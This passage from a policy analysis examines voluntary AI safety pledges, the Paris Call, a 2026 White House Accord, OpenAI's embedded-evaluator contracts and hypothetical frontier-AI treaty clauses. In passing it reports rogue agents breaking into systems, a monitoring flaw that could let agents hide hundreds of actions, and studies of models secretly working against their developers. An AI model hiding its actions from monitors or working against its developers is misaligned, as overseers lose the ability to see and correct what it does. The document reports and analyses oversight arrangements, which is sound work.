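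The problem is worse for frontier AI. A state can give up its own landmines without anyone else's permission, but the countries behind the Call cannot by themselves send evaluators into an American or Chinese laboratory. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA, and China did not sign the Call either. The next negotiators may still start from the Call's demands for testing and verification, since no US–China text covers those subjects in detail. The US–China channel has a better chance of becoming the model for warning other governments about incidents, because the two countries most likely to need it would have tried it first.

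Countries outside both groups have some choice about which text to support. India did not sign the Call and has not joined China's new organisation. The Tribune advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold", which the Call leaves undefined, before Washington and Beijing do.

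## What company pledges and evaluator contracts have passed on so far

AI companies promised in 2024 to set capability thresholds for their own models, though governments have not yet said which thresholds matter. This was one of a series of voluntary pledges that began at the White House in July 2023. California and New York have since made some of the same practices compulsory.

### The White House promises, repeated in Seoul

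In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market at the time. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulation covered much the same issues.

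In May 2024 sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The text opens with eight existing good practices, which match the eight White House promises in order and nearly word for word. In both, companies are to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Shared interests could explain a few matching items but are unlikely to explain eight in the same order. Nine of the sixteen companies had already made the White House promises. This fits the pattern in trade agreements, where most reused text comes from an agreement with a party in common.

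Each company then made a more demanding pledge to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It also pledged not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

Companies kept these promises unevenly. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a framework had published one by the end of 2025. Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the 2023 promises, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was about half the available points. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, though a company with good security has reasons not to publish the details.

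### Seoul's terms in European and American law

The central idea from Seoul is also in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs must adopt a safety framework and decide in advance how it will judge whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. It may proceed only if they are, much as companies promised in Seoul. The code also normally requires qualified independent evaluators to test the models it covers, whereas the companies in Seoul only agreed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". Meta made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign must still manage the same risks under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

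California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. Under the law, a company whose model crosses a threshold has to stop only if its own framework requires it. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

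New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and voted to ban the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and model the bill on California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The most exact borrowing is a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a measure of the total calculation that goes into training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed that September uses exactly those words to define a frontier model.

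No such wording connects these laws to Seoul, and lawmakers may have found the idea of thresholds elsewhere. Anthropic had published a framework with thresholds in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so the Seoul text partly recorded what two leading companies were already doing. Seoul probably had some influence on the EU's drafters, because the AI Act instructed them to take "international approaches" into account. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Company practice was therefore the more direct source for California's law, although the Seoul deadline had prompted several of those companies to write their frameworks.

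### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page national pledge. Sanger (2026) observed that it closely echoed the promises seven companies made in 2023. Four of the six companies were among those seven.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
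| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Form of promise | Companies "commit" | Companies "commit" | "we believe each company should" |
| Outside checks | External red-teaming | External evaluations "as appropriate" | External auditor and embedded experts |
| Timing | Until regulation covers the same issues | Framework due by February 2025 | No dates until December 2026 |

The Accord's wording is weaker than that of earlier pledges. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts it with the binding agreements its author used to negotiate for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, which have to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The companies that signed the Accord only "believe" that each of them "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. The text switches to "will" for regular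 meetings on standards and best practices. The article also calls the Accord less detailed than the 2023 promises.

The main addition is a promise by the companies, as Sanger describes it, to let outside experts work alongside their developers and warn about problems. He traces the idea to the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. Those inspectors work for an international body, whereas under the Accord each company hires its own auditor.

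Opinions of the Accord differ mainly over what should come next. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though with open questions. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. He thinks the government needs to act again.

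The Accord did acquire some machinery. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described as deadlines for four central goals. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the dates:

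- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that check models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

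The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a concern that plainly comes from the summer's break-ins rather than from any earlier pledge. The White House says the companies "committed" to the January standards, which is firmer than "should", but nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

### The promise of employee-like access

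Outside testers had worked with AI companies for years before the Accord. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Such tests show much more about how a finished model responds to questions and tasks than about how the company trained it or monitors the agents that work on the company's own systems.

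On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down until it had rogue agents under control. He pledged that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. He did not define "employee-like access", so others began to define it.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They set out five conditions:

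- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
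- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and they should be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, added recommendations on timing. It called for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising urgent concerns. Two of its authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, had been vice-chairs in the drafting of the EU code. If a later treaty resembles both texts, that may be because the same people worked on them.

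These proposals could build on AEF-1, a standard set of terms the Forum already had. The Forum named METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) among AEF-1's early uses. For that report, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

OpenAI had also tried an embedded evaluation before Altman made his promise. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The researchers used OpenAI's devices on its premises, accompanied by staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public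 got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

### OpenAI's November contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the organisations' tasks.

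Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can set its own priorities within that run. METR has agreed only in outline to a second study, of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it learns.

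Apollo disclosed its terms in the most detail. The table compares them with the summer pilot and the Forum's conditions.

| Subject | METR and Redwood pilot, July–August | Forum's conditions, September | Apollo contract, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Two people, three weeks | Not specified | Six people, four months |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation | Same as senior staff doing similar work | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
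| Staff | Some technical staff | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Pre-approved staff; others only after informing OpenAI |
| Publication | Broad summary | Findings and evidence | Two reports |
| Redaction | Evaluators could not independently disclose it | Time-limited, for listed reasons | For confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

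Apollo also agreed to publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who wants to reveal a problem through Apollo therefore needs OpenAI's cooperation or evidence that Apollo can check.

OpenAI can limit access for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a report on the project by the Russian technology site The Geek. The report gave no start date. Two reports in four months would be slightly more frequent than GovAI's minimum, but GovAI wanted ongoing assessments.

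### Which promise the contracts should be judged by

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, compared the contracts with Altman's words. She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. She argued that evaluators need to talk to employees because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

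Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the four organisations were well chosen and was glad that OpenAI had hired them voluntarily, but he concluded that the contracts did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work, and he cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The Forum's first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, and work meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers comes close to breaking that condition.

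OpenAI described the contracts differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. When their task requires it, evaluators can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. They can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time.

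The claim about standards is partly fair. The Forum and GovAI had published detailed terms two months earlier, but no company had to accept them, and the Forum wanted such conditions to become "increasingly standardized". AI companies also fear, according to CNA, that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. That might justify supervised devices and some redactions, but it is a weaker reason for restricting which employees an evaluator may talk to, since the evaluator would already be bound by confidentiality.

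The two sides also judged the contracts against different agreements. OpenAI said the contracts supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge of 12 September, which promised employee-like access. The accord was later and weaker, with companies saying only that they "should" have outside checks, so OpenAI could meet it. Four contracts with credible organisations look generous by that standard, but meagre compared with the access Altman had promised.

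The evaluators accepted less than some of their own people had asked for. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, and Charles Foster of METR had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. An evaluator that insisted on every condition might have got no access at all. Unlike the unions behind the Bangladesh Accord, it had no large customer or union federation on its side of the contract.

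### The Paris Call of November 2026

A week before announcing those contracts, OpenAI had signed a joint text with several governments. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video link, who included leaders, researchers and AI executives. The meeting ended with the "Paris Call for AI safety and security". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories:

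| Kind | Signatories on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

None of the four evaluators OpenAI hired was among them. SaferAI comes closest to being an evaluator, but it grades companies' risk management only from published documents. The organisations most likely to carry out the "independent third-party evaluation" that the text calls for therefore made no promises in it and gained no rights from it.

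Several of the most important actors were also missing from the signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Japan attended the meeting, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it among the first governments to endorse the Call, but it was not on the official list, which remained open to others.

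The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers would disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts assess the models, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. All of them would improve early warnings about serious incidents and consider a new mechanism for international cooperation.

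These promises are broader than the Accord and include more detail about what governments will do in return. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the promises, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up on them.

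The official copies also differ on verification. In the Élysée version, the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, so a later negotiator who claims that six governments already agreed on the need for it would have to explain the difference.

The Paris Call credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI in Évian, a UN Security Council session and the Call for Control with having "laid the groundwork". It omits the White House Accord, which two of the companies had signed six weeks earlier. It also omits the 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which has almost the same name.

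Macron launched that text too, in November 2018. Its nine principles were voluntary, and governments, companies and civil-society groups could all endorse it. About 80 states and 700 companies eventually did, including Microsoft, which had helped to promote it. The new Call has the same host, a similar title and the same three kinds of signatory, and was also left open to new signatories. The French government very probably reused the format. The content shows no comparable sign of reuse, since the older principles concern matters such as protecting elections and the public core of the internet. France's familiarity with the method could explain the resemblance even if nobody consulted the 2018 text.

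The United States stayed out of the older Call in 2018 but joined three years later, under a new president, so a government that refuses at first can still join if the text stays open. The next opportunity for the 2026 Call may come sooner. Libnanews reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the meeting and wants AI to be a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. But Britain had not signed the Call and might prefer terms built around its own AI Security Institute.

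### Whether weak first terms hold later ones down

A first agreement can set a floor that later ones add to, a ceiling on what anyone can get, or both. In the hypothetical example of inspection days, whichever state wanted to change the old number had to offer something in return for reopening it. Likewise, an evaluator who asks to read Slack messages now has to explain why Apollo managed without them, and a company that wants to ban all interviews has to explain why OpenAI allowed some.

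Companies' voluntary practices made California's law easier to pass, but they also seem to have limited what it could require. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The law prevents large developers from quietly abandoning frameworks that many of them had written voluntarily. But it adds little that the leading companies were not already doing, and the final version left out an audit requirement that would have been new to most of them.

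The evaluators' contracts give more support to the idea of a floor. OpenAI accepted two visitors in the summer pilot, and by November it had agreed to a team of six from Apollo alone. Apollo can also explain the redactions, which nobody could discuss under the pilot's terms. Weak first terms therefore did not prevent better ones within four months. The earlier terms may have had little to do with the improvement, though, because pressure on OpenAI had grown so much. The public had learned of the attack on Hugging Face, Altman had made his promise, and California sued the company the week of the announcement. If that pressure fades, the next contract may repeat the last one.

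The Accord carries a greater risk of becoming the upper limit for later rules, because some of its supporters want it to replace stronger ones. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". An American negotiator could make the same argument to governments that ask for mandatory evaluation. By contrast, Biden's officials used the 2023 promises as a step toward an executive order three months later. Neither text required the government to use it as it did, but the companies that made the 2023 promises had accepted that regulation would eventually replace them.

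The Forum called its conditions a minimum, and OpenAI calls its contracts a first phase. Such wording helps those seeking more than the current terms, since an evaluator can quote OpenAI's description when asking for wider access. But a company can easily describe weak terms as temporary, and OpenAI has set no date for a second phase.

The other companies may decide much of this before any government does. On 3 December they had four weeks to hire an external auditor, and Apollo's published terms were among the few recent models available. Copying them would save time, as copying does for trade negotiators. If the other companies copy Apollo's terms, approved interview lists and company confirmation of what employees say could become standard in the industry early in 2027.

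## What a first frontier AI treaty would pass on, clause by clause

Apollo's contract lasts four months, so its awkward terms could soon disappear. A treaty usually lasts for years, and governments that never joined it can still quote it. No treaty on frontier AI exists yet, but a hypothetical one can show which terms might outlast the reasons for them.

Suppose three states sign the first frontier AI treaty in 2027. State A is home to three leading AI companies and State B to one. State C has none, but worries about models built elsewhere. Only states can be parties to the treaty, so the four companies and two evaluators sign a linked operating agreement, as telephone companies did for INTELSAT.

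| Clause | Terms in the invented treaty |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Evaluator access | Both evaluators can see whatever a company's senior safety staff can see, including unreleased models |
| Publication | Evaluators publish their findings within 60 days; a company can redact security details for up to a year |
| Penalties | A company that breaks the rules pays its home state up to $20 million |
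| Exit | A state can leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests |

In 2031, thirty states start to negotiate a successor, and every delegation has read the 2027 text.

### A threshold that outlives its reason

Many drafters use training compute to decide which models to cover, as California's law does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they explain that nobody can reliably predict this before training, whereas anyone with access to the records can count the calculations used in training.

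The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen. Let T be the treaty's threshold and h the halving time in months. After t months, a developer can match a model that was at the threshold on the day of signing with

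compute needed = T / 2^(t/h)

| Years after signing | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Suppose the negotiators chose 10^26 because, in 2027, only models trained with more compute than that could break into well-defended computer systems on their own. By 2031, at the faster rate, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with a sixty-fourth of the compute, and the treaty would not cover it.

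The negotiators may also have liked 10^26 because it covered only a few rich companies. That reason weakens too. As companies spend more on training, dozens of them may pass 10^26 by 2031, which would be a reason to raise the number. State A would then want a higher one, to spare smaller companies the paperwork, while State C would want a lower one, to keep covering the same danger. Each could reject the other's proposal by pointing to 10^26, the only number both have ever accepted, so it could survive as a focal point even if neither government still thinks it is right.

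So far, drafters of treaty proposals have borrowed the unit of measurement from laws, FLOP of training compute, more than the number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, say that thresholds in laws set a precedent for treaty proposals. But the laws they cite use 10^25 FLOP (the EU's AI Act) or 10^26 (President Biden's order), while the proposals they review generally start lower, at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25. The highest proposed threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. A signed treaty would probably narrow that range, because later drafters would have one number that governments had agreed on.

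MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models had already exceeded the higher limit in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

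They also expect the threshold to change. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, another proposal has governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while two researchers who study such thresholds suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. If the halving time is eight months, the compute needed falls to about a third of its earlier level between annual meetings.

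### Evaluator access

The 2027 treaty lets evaluators see whatever senior safety staff can see. This standard adjusts when a company adopts new tools, so it should stay useful longer than a fixed list of documents to share. Evaluators would cite it if a fifth company offered them less access, and companies would cite it to refuse requests for more. The standard would become less useful if AI agents took over most of a company's research, because the staff themselves would then see less of it.

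The choice of evaluators could also carry over into later treaties. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which private firms would run routine, low-risk tests, and public bodies with security clearance would run tests of critical risks, which need access to a model's inner workings. Government institutes may be able to run those sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so they would have to accept one another's results. If the first treaty gave all the work to two private evaluators, a government that wanted to involve its own institute in 2031 would have to explain what was wrong with the existing evaluators.

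MIRI has published another version of its draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would require states to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors. Later treaties that copied this rule would also copy the weakness that Iran exploited when it excluded the nuclear inspectors who knew its sites best.

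Some inspection methods may become unnecessary. MIRI wants inspectors at data centres because today's chips cannot reliably report their activity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure reporting built into chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. A successor treaty could then replace many visits with remote checks, much as New START's negotiators dropped the permanent monitors at missile plants. But a state that distrusted the chips could insist on keeping the inspectors and cite the 2027 text in support.

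### Publishing what evaluators find

Under the 2027 terms, evaluators must publish their reports within 60 days, but a company with a listed reason can have material redacted for a year. Legislators and journalists would quote the deadline whenever a later treaty allowed more delay, and company lawyers would quote the exception. Both periods could come to look too long if companies replace their models every few months, because a report might describe a model that nobody uses any more and a redaction might outlast the model. The periods could also come to look too short, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers becomes more dangerous to publish when more people can act on it.

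Whether findings are confidential or public by default depends partly on which older field the drafters copy. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft follows the IAEA's confidentiality rules. Its agency may give governments a summary of test results, and its director may publish details if that could reduce the chance of human extinction. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, made factory reports public within six weeks.

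Both rules suited their original purpose, since bomb designs are dangerous to publish and reports of blocked fire exits are not. AI evaluations include both kinds of finding. If the first treaty applied the nuclear secrecy rule to all of them, a later government that wanted to publish ordinary safety failures would have to argue for an exception.

The first treaty also needs to avoid saying that a model has "passed" a safety test. The UK's AI institute has warned that its tests can't certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. If a company could present a clean evaluation as a safety certificate, its rivals would ask for the same right in 2031, even if better tests had since found dangers that the early ones missed.

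### Penalties

Fixed sums age worst because they shrink relative to revenue as companies grow. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $20 million fine is 0.05 per cent, and if revenue triples, it falls to less than 0.02 per cent. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would start at $1.2 billion and rise with revenue. Companies that join later will prefer to cite the $20 million fine as a precedent.

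If a penalty is never used, states can disagree about whether it worked. Under the 2027 treaty, State A fines its own companies, so it has little reason to be strict. If it has imposed no fines by 2031, it can claim that the companies complied, while State C can claim that the clause never worked. The record supports both claims unless the evaluators have published enough to show which is right.

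The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft goes much further, letting states respond to a suspected superintelligence project with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, even against countries that never joined. It justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many lawyers would reject that reading because they think self-defence covers at most an imminent attack. But if several major powers signed such a clause, another government could cite it as a precedent for bombing a biological laboratory.

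### Leaving and finishing

The exit clause is already standard treaty language. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty on missile defences and START I use nearly the same words, and the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft repeats the 1963 sentence exactly. The phrase has lasted because each state decides for itself whether it applies. North Korea relied on the clause when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still refuse to recognise that withdrawal.

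Notice periods vary more. MIRI's website draft would require twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to compete, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A later treaty that copied either period would also inherit the concern behind it. MIRI is mainly worried about a member leaving to build something dangerous, while Finke is worried about members staying bound while an outsider overtakes them.

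Earlier treaties offer less guidance on when a whole treaty should end. Finke surveyed eight agreements or treaty pairs on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and none set criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. This gap matters more for AI because most proposals for strict limits include lifting them once developers can build advanced models safely.

Finke suggests that the first agreement should limit AI for five years while a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on these conditions, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He takes this two-step approach from the ozone treaties, but they left the cuts to the second step, whereas he would restrict AI in the first and leave only the conditions for relaxing the limits to the second.

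Finke judges a possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger, respects sovereignty, can be verified by states, and has a successful precedent, in that order of priority. Precedent comes last because he assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would care more about what others had signed before.

### What drafters take from nuclear treaties

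MIRI makes the most systematic use of precedent. After each article of their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe comparable older treaties. Their preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their compute limit has a parallel in a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily join treaties. As a precedent for including it, they cite the arrangement with the United States and the IAEA under which it accepts nuclear inspections.

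They claim little for these parallels, writing that precedent shows states can carry out a plan, "not that it will be effective". The 1974 cap may not show even that much, since it entered into force only in 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

The drafts show signs of borrowing. The academic version keeps the Cold War term "national technical means", for satellites and other remote sensing, to make comparison with older treaties easier, although some governments may be abandoning the term. The website version calls its agency the ISIA, but one clause refers to verification by the "AIAI", which does not exist, and a note assigns the agency's job to the IAEA. These wrong names are probably left over from earlier texts, like the "Schedule of Colombia" in Canada's agreement with Peru.

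The two versions also show that treaties with similar wording can have very different decision-making rules. They have the same compute thresholds and many of the same sentences, but in the website version a council of fifteen states decides most questions by majority, while in the academic version the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

Critics think nuclear treaties are poor precedents for AI agreements. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collected the usual objections: nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy; software is harder to detect than a reactor; companies do much of the research; experts disagree about the dangers; and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas similarly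 complain that proposals for new AI institutions often rest on loose analogies and neglect treaty design.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious ideas respectable. In her view, learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. She cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. By one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

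This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one of copying nuclear clauses. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a close resemblance. The exit clause probably passes that test, because governments want a way out for similar reasons in both fields. The compute limit does not, because a 150-kiloton explosion was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974, while a training run of 10^24 operations produces a more capable model each year.

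### Limiting what a treaty passes on

Negotiators who foresee these problems can try to control how others use their text. The most direct method is a no-precedent clause, and the best-documented example comes from the ozone treaty. In 1990 developing countries wanted a fund to help them replace CFCs. The fund would be a modest $160 million over the first three years, but the White House feared that poorer countries would ask for a far more expensive one for climate change. It opposed the fund in May and accepted it in June, with conditions.

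Under the amended protocol, the fund is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. Negotiators also gave a reason in the preamble, which describes the cost of saving the ozone layer as predictable and the money as likely to make a substantial difference. An American delegate could later argue that neither was true of climate change.

The clause only partly worked. In the climate talks, developing countries asked for a fund like the ozone protocol's and did not get one. The 1992 convention instead used an existing facility linked to the World Bank, where donors had more influence. But the convention's promise to pay "agreed full incremental costs" closely follows the ozone protocol's "agreed incremental costs". In 2010 governments agreed to create the Green Climate Fund, whose board, like the ozone fund's committee, has equal numbers from developed and developing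 countries. The clause may have helped donors delay these arrangements, though they would probably have resisted a costly fund anyway.

A disclaimer also can't make people forget what happened. The United States said in 2008 that Kosovo's independence was no precedent for anywhere else, and in 2014 Crimea's parliament cited the Kosovo case when it declared independence from Ukraine. In the invented treaty, if State A insisted that its evaluator terms set no precedent, State C would have one less legal argument in 2031 but would still know what State A had been able to accept. The preamble is the better model, because later negotiators can see from a stated reason which cases the terms were meant for. If the parties wrote in the 2027 text that 10^26 reflected the abilities of models in that year, nobody could easily defend the number in 2031 without checking whether it still did.

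An expiry date forces the parties to defend the old terms or replace them. European governments used the 1970 deadline in INTELSAT's interim agreement to reduce American control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons obtained promises, including a test ban treaty by 1996, before agreeing to an indefinite extension, which left them no later expiry date to bargain with.

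Expiry has drawbacks too. Finke warns that companies confident that a treaty will end could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would have a date to aim for. The parties could also fail to agree on anything new.

Scheduled reviews are safer but weaker. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft calls for a conference in Geneva every three years. Its wording comes almost entirely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets the interval at five years. A single refusal could block any amendment to the articles. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about 23-fold between conferences, so the draft sensibly lets its council change the thresholds at other times by majority vote.

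The effect of a most-favoured clause on later agreements depends on who holds it. If the four companies hold it and a fifth company later negotiates lighter inspections, the first four can claim the same. If the evaluators hold it instead and win wider access to the fifth company, they can claim that access at the other four. Companies would resist giving evaluators this clause, but it would stop the first treaty's terms from becoming the most access evaluators could get.

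### Signing early or waiting

These tools matter most if the first treaty is weak, and the three states might do better to wait for a strong one. Let w be the benefit of a weak treaty signed now and S the extra benefit of a strong one later. Let q be the chance of getting the strong treaty if the states wait, and r the chance if they sign the weak one first. Signing early is better if

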